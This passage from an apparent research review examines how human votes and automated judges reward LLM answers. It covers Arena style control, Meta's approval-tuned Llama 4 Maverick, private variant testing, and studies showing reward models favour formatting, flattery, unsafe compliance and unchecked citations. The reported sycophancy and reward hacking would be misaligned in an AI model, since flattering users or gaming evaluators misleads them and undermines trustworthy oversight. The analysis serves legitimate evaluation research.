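| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting the ranking for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven benchmarks. None of the drops was statistically significant, and they aren't seven independent results, because many of the same models appear in several comparisons. The comparison with the broadest index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that the adjustment moved the most. The study therefore gives no reason to think the adjusted ranking measures capability better, and only weak evidence that it is worse.

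### A bias to remove or part of a good answer

Zilinskas and colleagues describe two readings of their results, which could both be true. Formatting may sway voters regardless of what an answer says, in which case style control removes a bias. Better models may also organise their answers more clearly, in which case style control discards part of what made those answers good.

The models that voters preferred used more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60 between a model's rating and its average use of bold, lists and headers. Voters may have favoured the formatting itself, or more capable models may have used more of it. Even a clear result from the benchmarks would not have settled the question. If capable models happen to use more formatting, a bias towards formatting would raise their ranking and make the raw votes agree better with the benchmarks.

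The researchers think an experiment could decide between the two. An arena would keep an answer's content fixed, add or remove formatting at random, and see whether the votes changed. If formatting works as a signal, the change should be larger after one question than after several. LMSYS said in 2024 that it also wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

Such an experiment would show whether formatting alone wins votes, but not whether those votes are mistaken. People may prefer the formatted version because it is easier to use. To separate usefulness from taste, the arena would also have to measure something like how quickly and accurately readers could use each version.

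Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side until someone runs the experiment. This seems right, and fairly candid, since Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, which describes its default setting as removing the influence of length and formatting.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta publicized the Arena score of a model it had tuned for these votes. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), an "experimental chat version" of its new model Maverick had scored 1417, which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Maverick that people could download was a different model. Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 4* called it a slight to Meta's community that the company had not released the high-scoring version.

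Arena's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear it had customised the experimental Llama 4 model "to optimize for human preference." They also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoji. With style control, the experimental model dropped from second to fifth. The released version came 32nd when Arena tested it.

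The gap of 30 places suggests that tuning a model for approval can have a large effect on how voters rate it. Style control removed only three of those places, so the four features it measures probably account for a small part of the difference. Voters may have liked the emoji or a friendlier tone, which style control doesn't measure, or the tuned version may have given better answers.

The episode doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, because Meta didn't change only the style of a single model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says that the tested version was called a Maverick optimised for conversation, and that it was unclear how much difference the modification made. Rankings also exaggerate small differences, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. Meta had also tested many versions on Arena before the launch, so the one it advertised may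 have scored well partly by chance.

There is also no good measure of how the tuning affected quality. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models it then tracked, on an index built from benchmarks rather than votes. Outside researchers couldn't run the same tests on the experimental version without access to it. Meta's own results are of little help. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had denied a separate accusation that it trained Llama 4 on the test questions.

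### Testing 27 versions in private

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Arena before launching Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten. They argued that Arena gave a few large companies an unfair advantage by letting them test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard.

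Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each copy's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what to expect after 1,000 votes. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

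The rest of the advantage comes from real differences in how much voters like each version. If the 27 versions also differ in popularity with a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner will score about 45 points above the average version. About 9 of those points are luck and will disappear as new people vote, but the other 36 will remain. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which they had considered good enough to release, and these scored 1059 and 1097.

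Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were consistent with equal strength. This is true, but a company that picks the higher score benefits from that error. Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, which put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

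The advantage that Arena estimates shrinks to zero, so it can only be luck and doesn't include the gain from choosing the version that voters like most. Arena regards that gain as legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but its votes only show which version is most popular. If voters favour emoji or confident answers for their own sake, testing 27 versions helps a company find the one that best suits voters' tastes, even if it never trains on the votes.

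The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret and unfair. Arena said that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. The passage Willison (2024) quoted from the rules a year before the dispute allows developers to test unreleased models anonymously, but it doesn't mention testing many versions and choosing among them. Arena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, although it had just listed a version of Maverick that wasn't publicly available.

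Companies that test more versions also collect more prompts and votes to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained a model on different mixtures of examples, keeping the total amount of training the same. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little improvement on other tasks.

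Arena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. This objection fairly limits the claim about the leaderboard, but the experiment is still useful evidence about training for approval, because the researchers changed the training data themselves and the gain was largest on the test that most resembled that data.

### What the rules allow now

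Arena has since tightened its rules. In September 2025, it began marking the scores of models it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version, which guards against scores that are high by luck. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of 30 April, would have excluded the experimental Maverick. It allows only models that are publicly available or due for release within two weeks. For an unreleased model, the developer must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

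Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on testing, such as three versions at a time. Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* includes neither measure. Developers can still test multiple versions, subject to Arena's capacity, and receive the results and conversation data privately. A company can therefore test 27 versions and keep the one voters like best, provided it releases that version.

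## Finding winning features automatically in preference data

Arena and Compar:IA measured features chosen in advance, such as length and bold text, an approach that misses anything nobody thought to count. Movva and colleagues built a tool that finds features by comparing the two answers in each pair, then checks which features are associated with winning.

### From a pair of answers to a named feature

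The tool first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text so that similar texts get similar lists. It then subtracts one list from the other:

d = e_A − e_B

The result, d, describes how answer A differs from answer B, but its individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, therefore rewrites d as a sum of recurring patterns:

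d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Each v is a pattern that the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z is the strength of that pattern in one pair. Training brings the sum as close to d as possible while allowing only about four of the 32 z's to be nonzero in a typical pair. If the seventh pattern is heavy formatting, z₇ is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does. Movva and colleagues used 32 patterns because adding more produced redundant patterns and hardly improved predictions.

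The network is not given the votes, so the features describe only how the answers differ. The votes can then reveal only what people think of those differences. If both answers in every pair had headings, nobody could learn from the votes whether people like headings. This problem grows when models all adopt the same habits. Two of the datasets show that the way answers differ depends on where they come from. For both PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to talk with a model about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers, which differed mainly in content.

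Next, a language model names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what separates the answers. A second language model then judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs better fits that description. The researchers keep the name if these judgements correlate significantly with the z's. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough, so a name can describe its feature fairly loosely. Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before relying on a name.

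The last step fits the length-controlled regression separately for each feature:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and β and γ measure how strongly the feature and the length difference are associated with winning. Length is the only control, so several features could predict the votes for the same reason. But when the researchers ran a regression for each of five datasets with its ten strongest features together, 47 of the 50 features still predicted the votes.

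### Different voters reward opposite features

Arena's voters favoured formatting (+19 points) and disliked refusals (−31), but other datasets gave quite different results:

| Source of the votes | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, early comparisons from Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
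| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Developers often combine several such datasets, so their model learns from contradictory votes. People also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, an answer lost 48 points if it used paragraphs instead of bullet points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs.

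Some of these features would be risky to reward. HH-RLHF's annotators may have disliked responses that expressed uncertainty because a better answer was available. A model trained on their votes could learn to sound certain even when it doesn't know the answer.

In the published version of their paper, Movva and colleagues explain that they left out questions with objectively correct answers because correctness may decide most of those votes, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied questions of this kind, including 1,367 mathematical and logical ones from Arena. They scored the answers on 12 attributes, mostly with language models, and found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of the votes. The result for correctness is encouraging, but they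 defined plausibility as sounding right, whether or not the answer is true.

### How much of the vote the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted the winning answer using AUC. This is the probability that the prediction gives answer A a better chance in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won, so guessing scores 0.5. The short list of readable features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model that read the full text scored 0.766. The features' improvement over guessing was therefore about two-thirds of the reward model's.

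Some annotators had also written down why they chose an answer. In 60% of cases, their explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Finding the features before looking at the votes seems to help. Inverse Constitutional AI, a rival method, shows a language model pairs of answers with the winners marked and asks it to propose principles behind the choices. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, 28 of its 50 principles predicted votes, against 43 of their tool's 50 features, and it missed the Arena voters' preference for formatting and for unsafe answers. Prolific, a company that sells human feedback, reports a similarly disappointing result in *The State of HUMAINE*. It had a language model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into features, such as whether an answer cites named sources.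 It then scored the features without revealing who had won. Adding them lowered the accuracy of its predictions, which had been about 66%, by 1.4 points.

Prolific also asked people to rate the models overall and on four dimensions, and a single factor explained 65% of the variation in their ratings. Prolific attributes this to a halo effect and thinks the match with its 66% accuracy is probably not a coincidence. But there is no particular reason for the two figures to match, because the 65% is a share of variance and the 66% is a share of correct guesses, where random guessing would get 50%.

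Prolific's more useful result concerns which model wrote the answer. This table gives the odds of winning for an answer with one standard deviation more of a feature, relative to an otherwise equal one:

| Feature | All votes together | After controlling for the models' strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 1.33 | 1.12 |
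| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

About 60% of the apparent reward for sycophancy came from differences between models. Movva and colleagues did not control for these differences, so their estimate for formatting on Arena is probably too high. The estimate for bold text on Compar:IA was also too high without this control.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model 25 times on different parts of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. They compared how well the model judged the same pair of answers when it had trained on that pair and when the pair was held out. In PRISM, these results depended most on which models had written the answers. The reward models had learned to favour the style of models that people usually preferred, and they also relied too much on length and compliance.

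Testing one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), sentiment and politeness each had almost no correlation with people's choices, but such features still improved a reward model when it could combine them. Combinations don't always matter, though. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested whether the value of citing varied sources depended on an answer's length, and found a significant effect in only one of ten analyses.

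Many of the features may still cause people to vote as they do. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports a case in which ordinary choices were a good guide to causes. The researchers fitted a regression to language models' choices between numbers and between names, then varied one feature while holding the others as constant as possible. The regression's predictions correlated with the new results at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. But a number has so few properties that an analyst can list most of the ones that might matter, which nobody can do for a page of advice, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of headings.

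### Reversing 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues used one of their features, refusal, to change what a reward model learned. They read the Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied.

The researchers trained a small reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It answered only 8.9% of the safety questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, presumably because it had learned that refusals lose. They then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the winner, and retrained the model. With 1,000 reversals, its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, while its results on other subjects, such as mathematics, stayed within the margin of error.

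This is good evidence that those votes had been teaching the reward model to favour unsafe answers, because the researchers changed only the labels in the data. But the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the new scores, so the experiment can't show whether one would refuse dangerous requests or start refusing harmless ones too.

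The tool found that refusals lose, which could equally have meant that voters were tired of needless refusals. People read the examples, decided that the voters were wrong and chose which votes to reverse. The improvement came from combining the tool's search with a human judgement about quality that was missing from the votes.

When Movva and colleagues applied the same correction to Arena's leaderboard ratings, 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 66%.

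### Reward models with adjustable weights

Reversing labels requires training the reward model again. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one that a developer can adjust directly, because its score is a weighted sum of features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

The z's come from a sparse autoencoder placed halfway through a language model, and the weights are learned from ordinary preference data. The version based on Llama 3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. A language model names the features, as in Movva's method. A feature it described as harmful actions and advice received a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations received a positive weight.

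To test the controls, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else. This is partly arithmetic, since changing a weight by Δw changes an answer's score by Δw × z, where z is the feature's activation, and z is zero wherever the feature is inactive. But the experiment also showed that this feature was active mainly on the answers the researchers wanted to favour.

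The readable design didn't make the reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with more parameters. But the feature names can be misleading here too. One of the examples for a feature named "derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about tourists in a bar, so a developer who increased the penalty on it might train a model to avoid harmless jokes.

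*HARVE* (2026) instead adjusts the final weights of an existing reward model. It uses examples in which the reward model scored an answer that exploits its weaknesses above a good answer. It averages the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers across these examples, then makes the score less sensitive to that average difference. Somebody therefore has to recognise the hacking before the method can be used, just as somebody had to decide that Arena's voters were wrong about refusals.

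A developer might also look inside an ordinary reward model for the components that contribute most to its score and change those. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested this approach on two reward models. For about 695 pairs of answers, Nadaf calculated how much each component added to the score, then swapped the component's activity between the two answers and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so components that contributed more did not tend to have larger effects when changed. Nadaf thinks other parts of the network may compensate for the change.

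Zhang's weights avoid this difficulty because nothing in the network comes after them, but they can only predict how the scores of existing answers will change. A language model trained on the new scores will write different answers, with many features changing at once.

### Whether people reward what they say they value

A developer could skip the votes and ask people what they want, a measure marketers call stated importance. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two approaches using the PRISM dataset. Before talking to any model, 1,396 people rated how important it was to them that AI answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then scored 29,347 answers from 1 to 100, usually about four per prompt.

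Their scores favoured several features the survey had not mentioned. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, and one with more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1 points. These estimates control for the prompt and the model that wrote the answer.

To see whether people rewarded what they had called important, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each attribute vary from person to person:

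weight = β + γ × S

S is how highly the person ranks this attribute compared with the other attributes, in standard deviations. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. The researchers estimated it with three measures of each attribute:

| Measure of the attribute | For "factual", for example | Average γ |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match the survey question | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
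| Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict perceptions | A mix that includes length and lists | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model that wrote the answer | How factual they found its answers | 0.85 |

People who cared more about factual answers gave higher scores to models that others considered factual, but not to answers with more numbers and names. The link with perceived factuality is small, less than one point on a 100-point scale, but statistically clear.

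A halo effect could have produced this result, because people tended to find the same models good on every attribute, with an average correlation of 0.92. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the effect of each model's general popularity, which reduced γ to 0.29, still clearly above zero. When they matched people's priorities with the wrong attributes, γ averaged about zero. The priorities therefore contain some information about specific attributes.

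The text features were poor measures of what people perceive, so the zero result for them doesn't show that people misjudge their own tastes. The density of numbers and names had almost no association with how factual an answer seemed, while length had a clearer one. A developer who learns that users want facts, and rewards numbers and names because they are easy to count, may not give users what they asked for.

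Specific requests in participants' written feedback were more informative. The estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers in every conversation would give length about 6 points less weight than someone who never did, roughly enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The researchers' text-matching rules found such requests from only 7% of participants, though the rules missed most indirect ones. By comparison, 24% had asked for longer answers at least once.

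Information about individual people hardly improved predictions of which answer they would prefer. A single formula for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding people's written feedback from other conversations, the most useful personal information, raised this by 0.13 points, while a more flexible formula for everyone raised it by 1.11. People did differ consistently in how much they liked length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate one person's taste. The answers came from models of late 2023, so the size of each preference may have changed since.

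### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

Some ratings may not reflect a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's ratings. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question were almost unrelated from one survey to the next. Such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot that depends on the question's wording.

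In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly identical exchanges reflected no real preference, but this share applies only to inconsistent ratings, not to PRISM as a whole. Some of the inconsistencies may have arisen because participants rated several answers side by side, and a plain greeting can look better or worse depending on the others.

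That explanation doesn't fit the second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a request was. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency would not mostly average out over many raters, as random inconsistency would. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether leaving these raters out would produce a better reward model.

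They argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which remained among people who had passed attention checks. If checking every rating would cost too much, they say, a developer could repeat a small sample. Repeating a sample would also help to explain why prediction stalls at about 66%. Prolific says it can't tell whether the remaining votes are noise or follow something it hasn't measured, because it hasn't asked people to judge the same pair twice. If people often reverse their own verdicts, a longer list of features won't predict those votes any better.

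## Changing one feature at a time to test an evaluator

Zilinskas and colleagues suggested testing voters by changing an answer's formatting but not its content. Other researchers have already run this kind of test, mostly on reward models and language-model judges, varying tone and citations as well as formatting.

These tests show whether a feature changes the verdict, but not whether it changes quality.

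### Removing the formatting from finished answers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained a certain kind of formatting and removed it, making 200 pairs for each kind. They then asked several evaluators to compare the two versions. The table shows how often four of them preferred the formatted version, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
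|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, a retrained FsfairX | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

The evaluators agree only about bold text, so a developer needs to test the particular evaluator it trains with. Retraining an evaluator to remove some biases may also strengthen others. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, which did not include formatting, and it has a stronger preference for lists than FsfairX.

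A win rate doesn't measure the size of a preference. A reward model that scored every bold version 0.01 higher would prefer bold in 100% of pairs, but a language model would gain almost no reward in training by using more bold text.

Zhang and colleagues consider 50% the right result for an unbiased reward model, because the two versions have the same content. This assumes that formatting doesn't help the reader, but it probably does in a long list of instructions.

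### Edits that change more than intended

A program can delete bold markers without changing the words, but researchers usually ask a language model to make an answer friendlier or less technical, and the rewrite may change other things too. For example, several studies have used a set of GPT-4 rewrites that add rich formatting or references to answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites the original finding that such changes sway both people and language-model judges. But *VoirDire* (2026), which uses the same rewrites, notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. Some of the evaluators may therefore have been rewarding better explanations.

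Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* that asking a model to change one feature of a text can change others too. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for the effect of starting with a consonant.

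Their remedy is to rewrite the answer twice. The second rewrite restores the original feature, so the review again begins with a vowel, but the typos stay corrected. For an answer that had the feature to begin with, the estimate is

effect = r(rewritten twice) − r(rewritten once)

where r is the reward model's score. The twice-rewritten review also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero, as it should be.

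Rewriting twice works if the rewriter makes the same accidental changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. Correcting typos meets the first condition, but that condition may fail when the feature being changed is length. Models tend to add facts when they lengthen an answer and remove them when they shorten it, so the second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference.

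When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also found that OffsetBias had reduced the effect of length by less than it seemed, and might have started penalising complexity.

### Five features, judged by models and people

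*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare evaluators with people. It tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs of answers, one with more of the feature than the other. Four reward models and three language-model judges chose between the answers in each pair. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice was taken as the human preference. Most of these people were paid raters, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise.

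The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The margin of error for people is about 10 points, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Some bias towards length therefore remains even with double rewriting, although the edit may have added information as well as words. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol.

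The gap between reward models and people was smallest for structure. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority of people in only 12.6% of pairs. Disagreement was low partly because both groups chose the structured version so often. Even two evaluators that chose independently, each preferring structure 89.5% of the time, would disagree in only 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 ≈ 19% of pairs.

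The paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is presumably a misprint. If the printed instruction had been used, both versions would have stayed structured, and people probably wouldn't have preferred one of them so strongly.

People preferred the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models preferred it slightly less often. Despite these similar overall rates, the reward models and people disagreed in 40.6% of pairs. The language-model judges chose the flattering version much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

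Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In pairs edited so that jargon was the main difference, people preferred the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Answers with jargon may have won in the training data because they were also more expert or more precise. Structured answers won 65.5% of the time in the training data and about 90% of the time in the edited pairs. The prompts and raters were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that an observed association can overstate or understate the effect of an edit.

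### Checking the verdict against quality

The people in this study chose flattery about half the time, so a reward model trained to match their choices exactly would learn to reward flattery over the better answer in those cases.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) comes closer to testing quality. The researchers start with pairs in which one answer is already known to be better, then rewrite both so that the worse answer has the more appealing style. A judge that now chooses the worse answer has made a mistake, provided the rewriting didn't change which one was better. The researchers need to assume only that style matters less than the original difference in quality, not that it is worthless. The design can't show what a judge should do when two answers are otherwise equally good, as they are in most controlled edits.

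None of these studies measured how well readers could use each version, which would show more directly whether structure helps.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Researchers can check one part of an answer's quality directly by reading the pages it cites to see whether they support its claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on a version of Arena for models that search the web, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited.

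Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 in the formula for predicting votes, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Each kind was therefore associated with roughly a third higher odds of winning, on a standardized scale. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with the votes.

The result suggests that visitors reward the appearance of evidence without checking it. But Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also cover more of the subject. A much better test would replace supporting citations with irrelevant ones and leave the text unchanged.

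*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found a different pattern among experts, who could look at the sources. In 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, 102 researchers preferred more varied citations but fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a win rate 1.8 percentage points higher, and the same increase in the number of citations with a win rate 3.5 points lower. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, the figures were +11.7 and −6.5 points. Experts in that set also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points. These results are correlational too, but they are a good reason for developers not to assume that adding citations will please everyone.

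The same study included a controlled experiment, although only four language models judged it. The researchers altered the reference list of one answer in each of the 169 pairs and left its text alone:

| Change to the reference list | Fall in preference for the altered answer |
|---|---|
| Future publication years, wrong past years or scrambled titles | 5.9 to 20.1 points |
| Web addresses swapped between references | 2.0 to 4.0 points |

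The judges were right to mark these answers down, since every change made them worse, but they don't seem to have been checking whether the references were correct. Wrong past years lowered preference by 2.7 to 9.2 points more than future years did, even though a future year is obviously wrong. Perhaps the past years made the research look out of date to the judges. The judges couldn't open links, and swapping the web addresses had the smallest effect, significant for only two of the four judges, even though it would send readers to the wrong papers.

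The experts did not judge the altered lists, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed more of the errors. It does show that a model trained on these judges' verdicts could earn nearly full credit for references that look right but lead to the wrong place.

### Judges that seem to prefer their own answers

Tests of evaluators can also exaggerate bias. Several studies have reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers. A strong model may do so because its answers are better, so earlier researchers looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse and counted a vote for that answer as self-preference.

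*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that these questions are also hard for the judge. A model that can't solve a problem may not recognise the right solution either. If it chose between the two answers at random, it would pick its own wrong answer 50% of the time without any bias towards it.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

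self-preference = P(chooses its own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer)

Both probabilities are for choosing the wrong answer over the same better one. Here are three of the results:

| Judge and task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
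| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

Llama showed no particular preference for its own mistakes, and GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own weaker summaries than other models' weaker summaries. Across 37,448 comparisons, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining results are harder to dismiss, because Qwen's 19-point preference is large and several of the bigger models showed similar preferences on the general-knowledge questions.

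The correction may remove too much if a judge favours the style of other models from the same developer and one of those models supplies the substitute answer, because the subtraction then hides that preference. It may remove too little if the substitutes are worse than the judge's own answers, since a wrong answer can be anything from a small mistake to nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models of similar ability, so the correction is less likely to be removing far too little. But for subjective tasks such as summarising, they relied on other language models to decide which answer was better.

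The correction doesn't make the verdicts right. Qwen still gave its wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, so training on those verdicts would reward mistakes. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge favours its own answers, the developer can use a judge from another company. If it can't tell good answers from bad ones, the developer needs a more capable judge or a way to check the answers.

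### How little biased data it takes

Reward models learn formatting preferences easily. Zhang and colleagues took preference data, removed every answer containing the formatting they wanted to study, and then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
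| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500. A few hundred pairs are enough because the winner and loser in each differ only in formatting, which leaves the reward model no other way to predict the choice, and no other examples contradict them. Ordinary preference data also contains formatted answers that lose, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect there.

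Language models trained with the resulting reward models used more bold text and lists. Deleting the biased pairs from the reward model's training data didn't prevent this. The deletion also removed 57% of the preference data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 71.4% to 64.4%.

A better method was to train the reward model to give two scores, one that tracks the amount of formatting and one that is uncorrelated with it. This reduced the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the difficult questions. But if people prefer structured answers about 90% of the time, as they did in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, a reward model that has no preference for lists may fail to reward something readers value.

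### Corrections that create new problems

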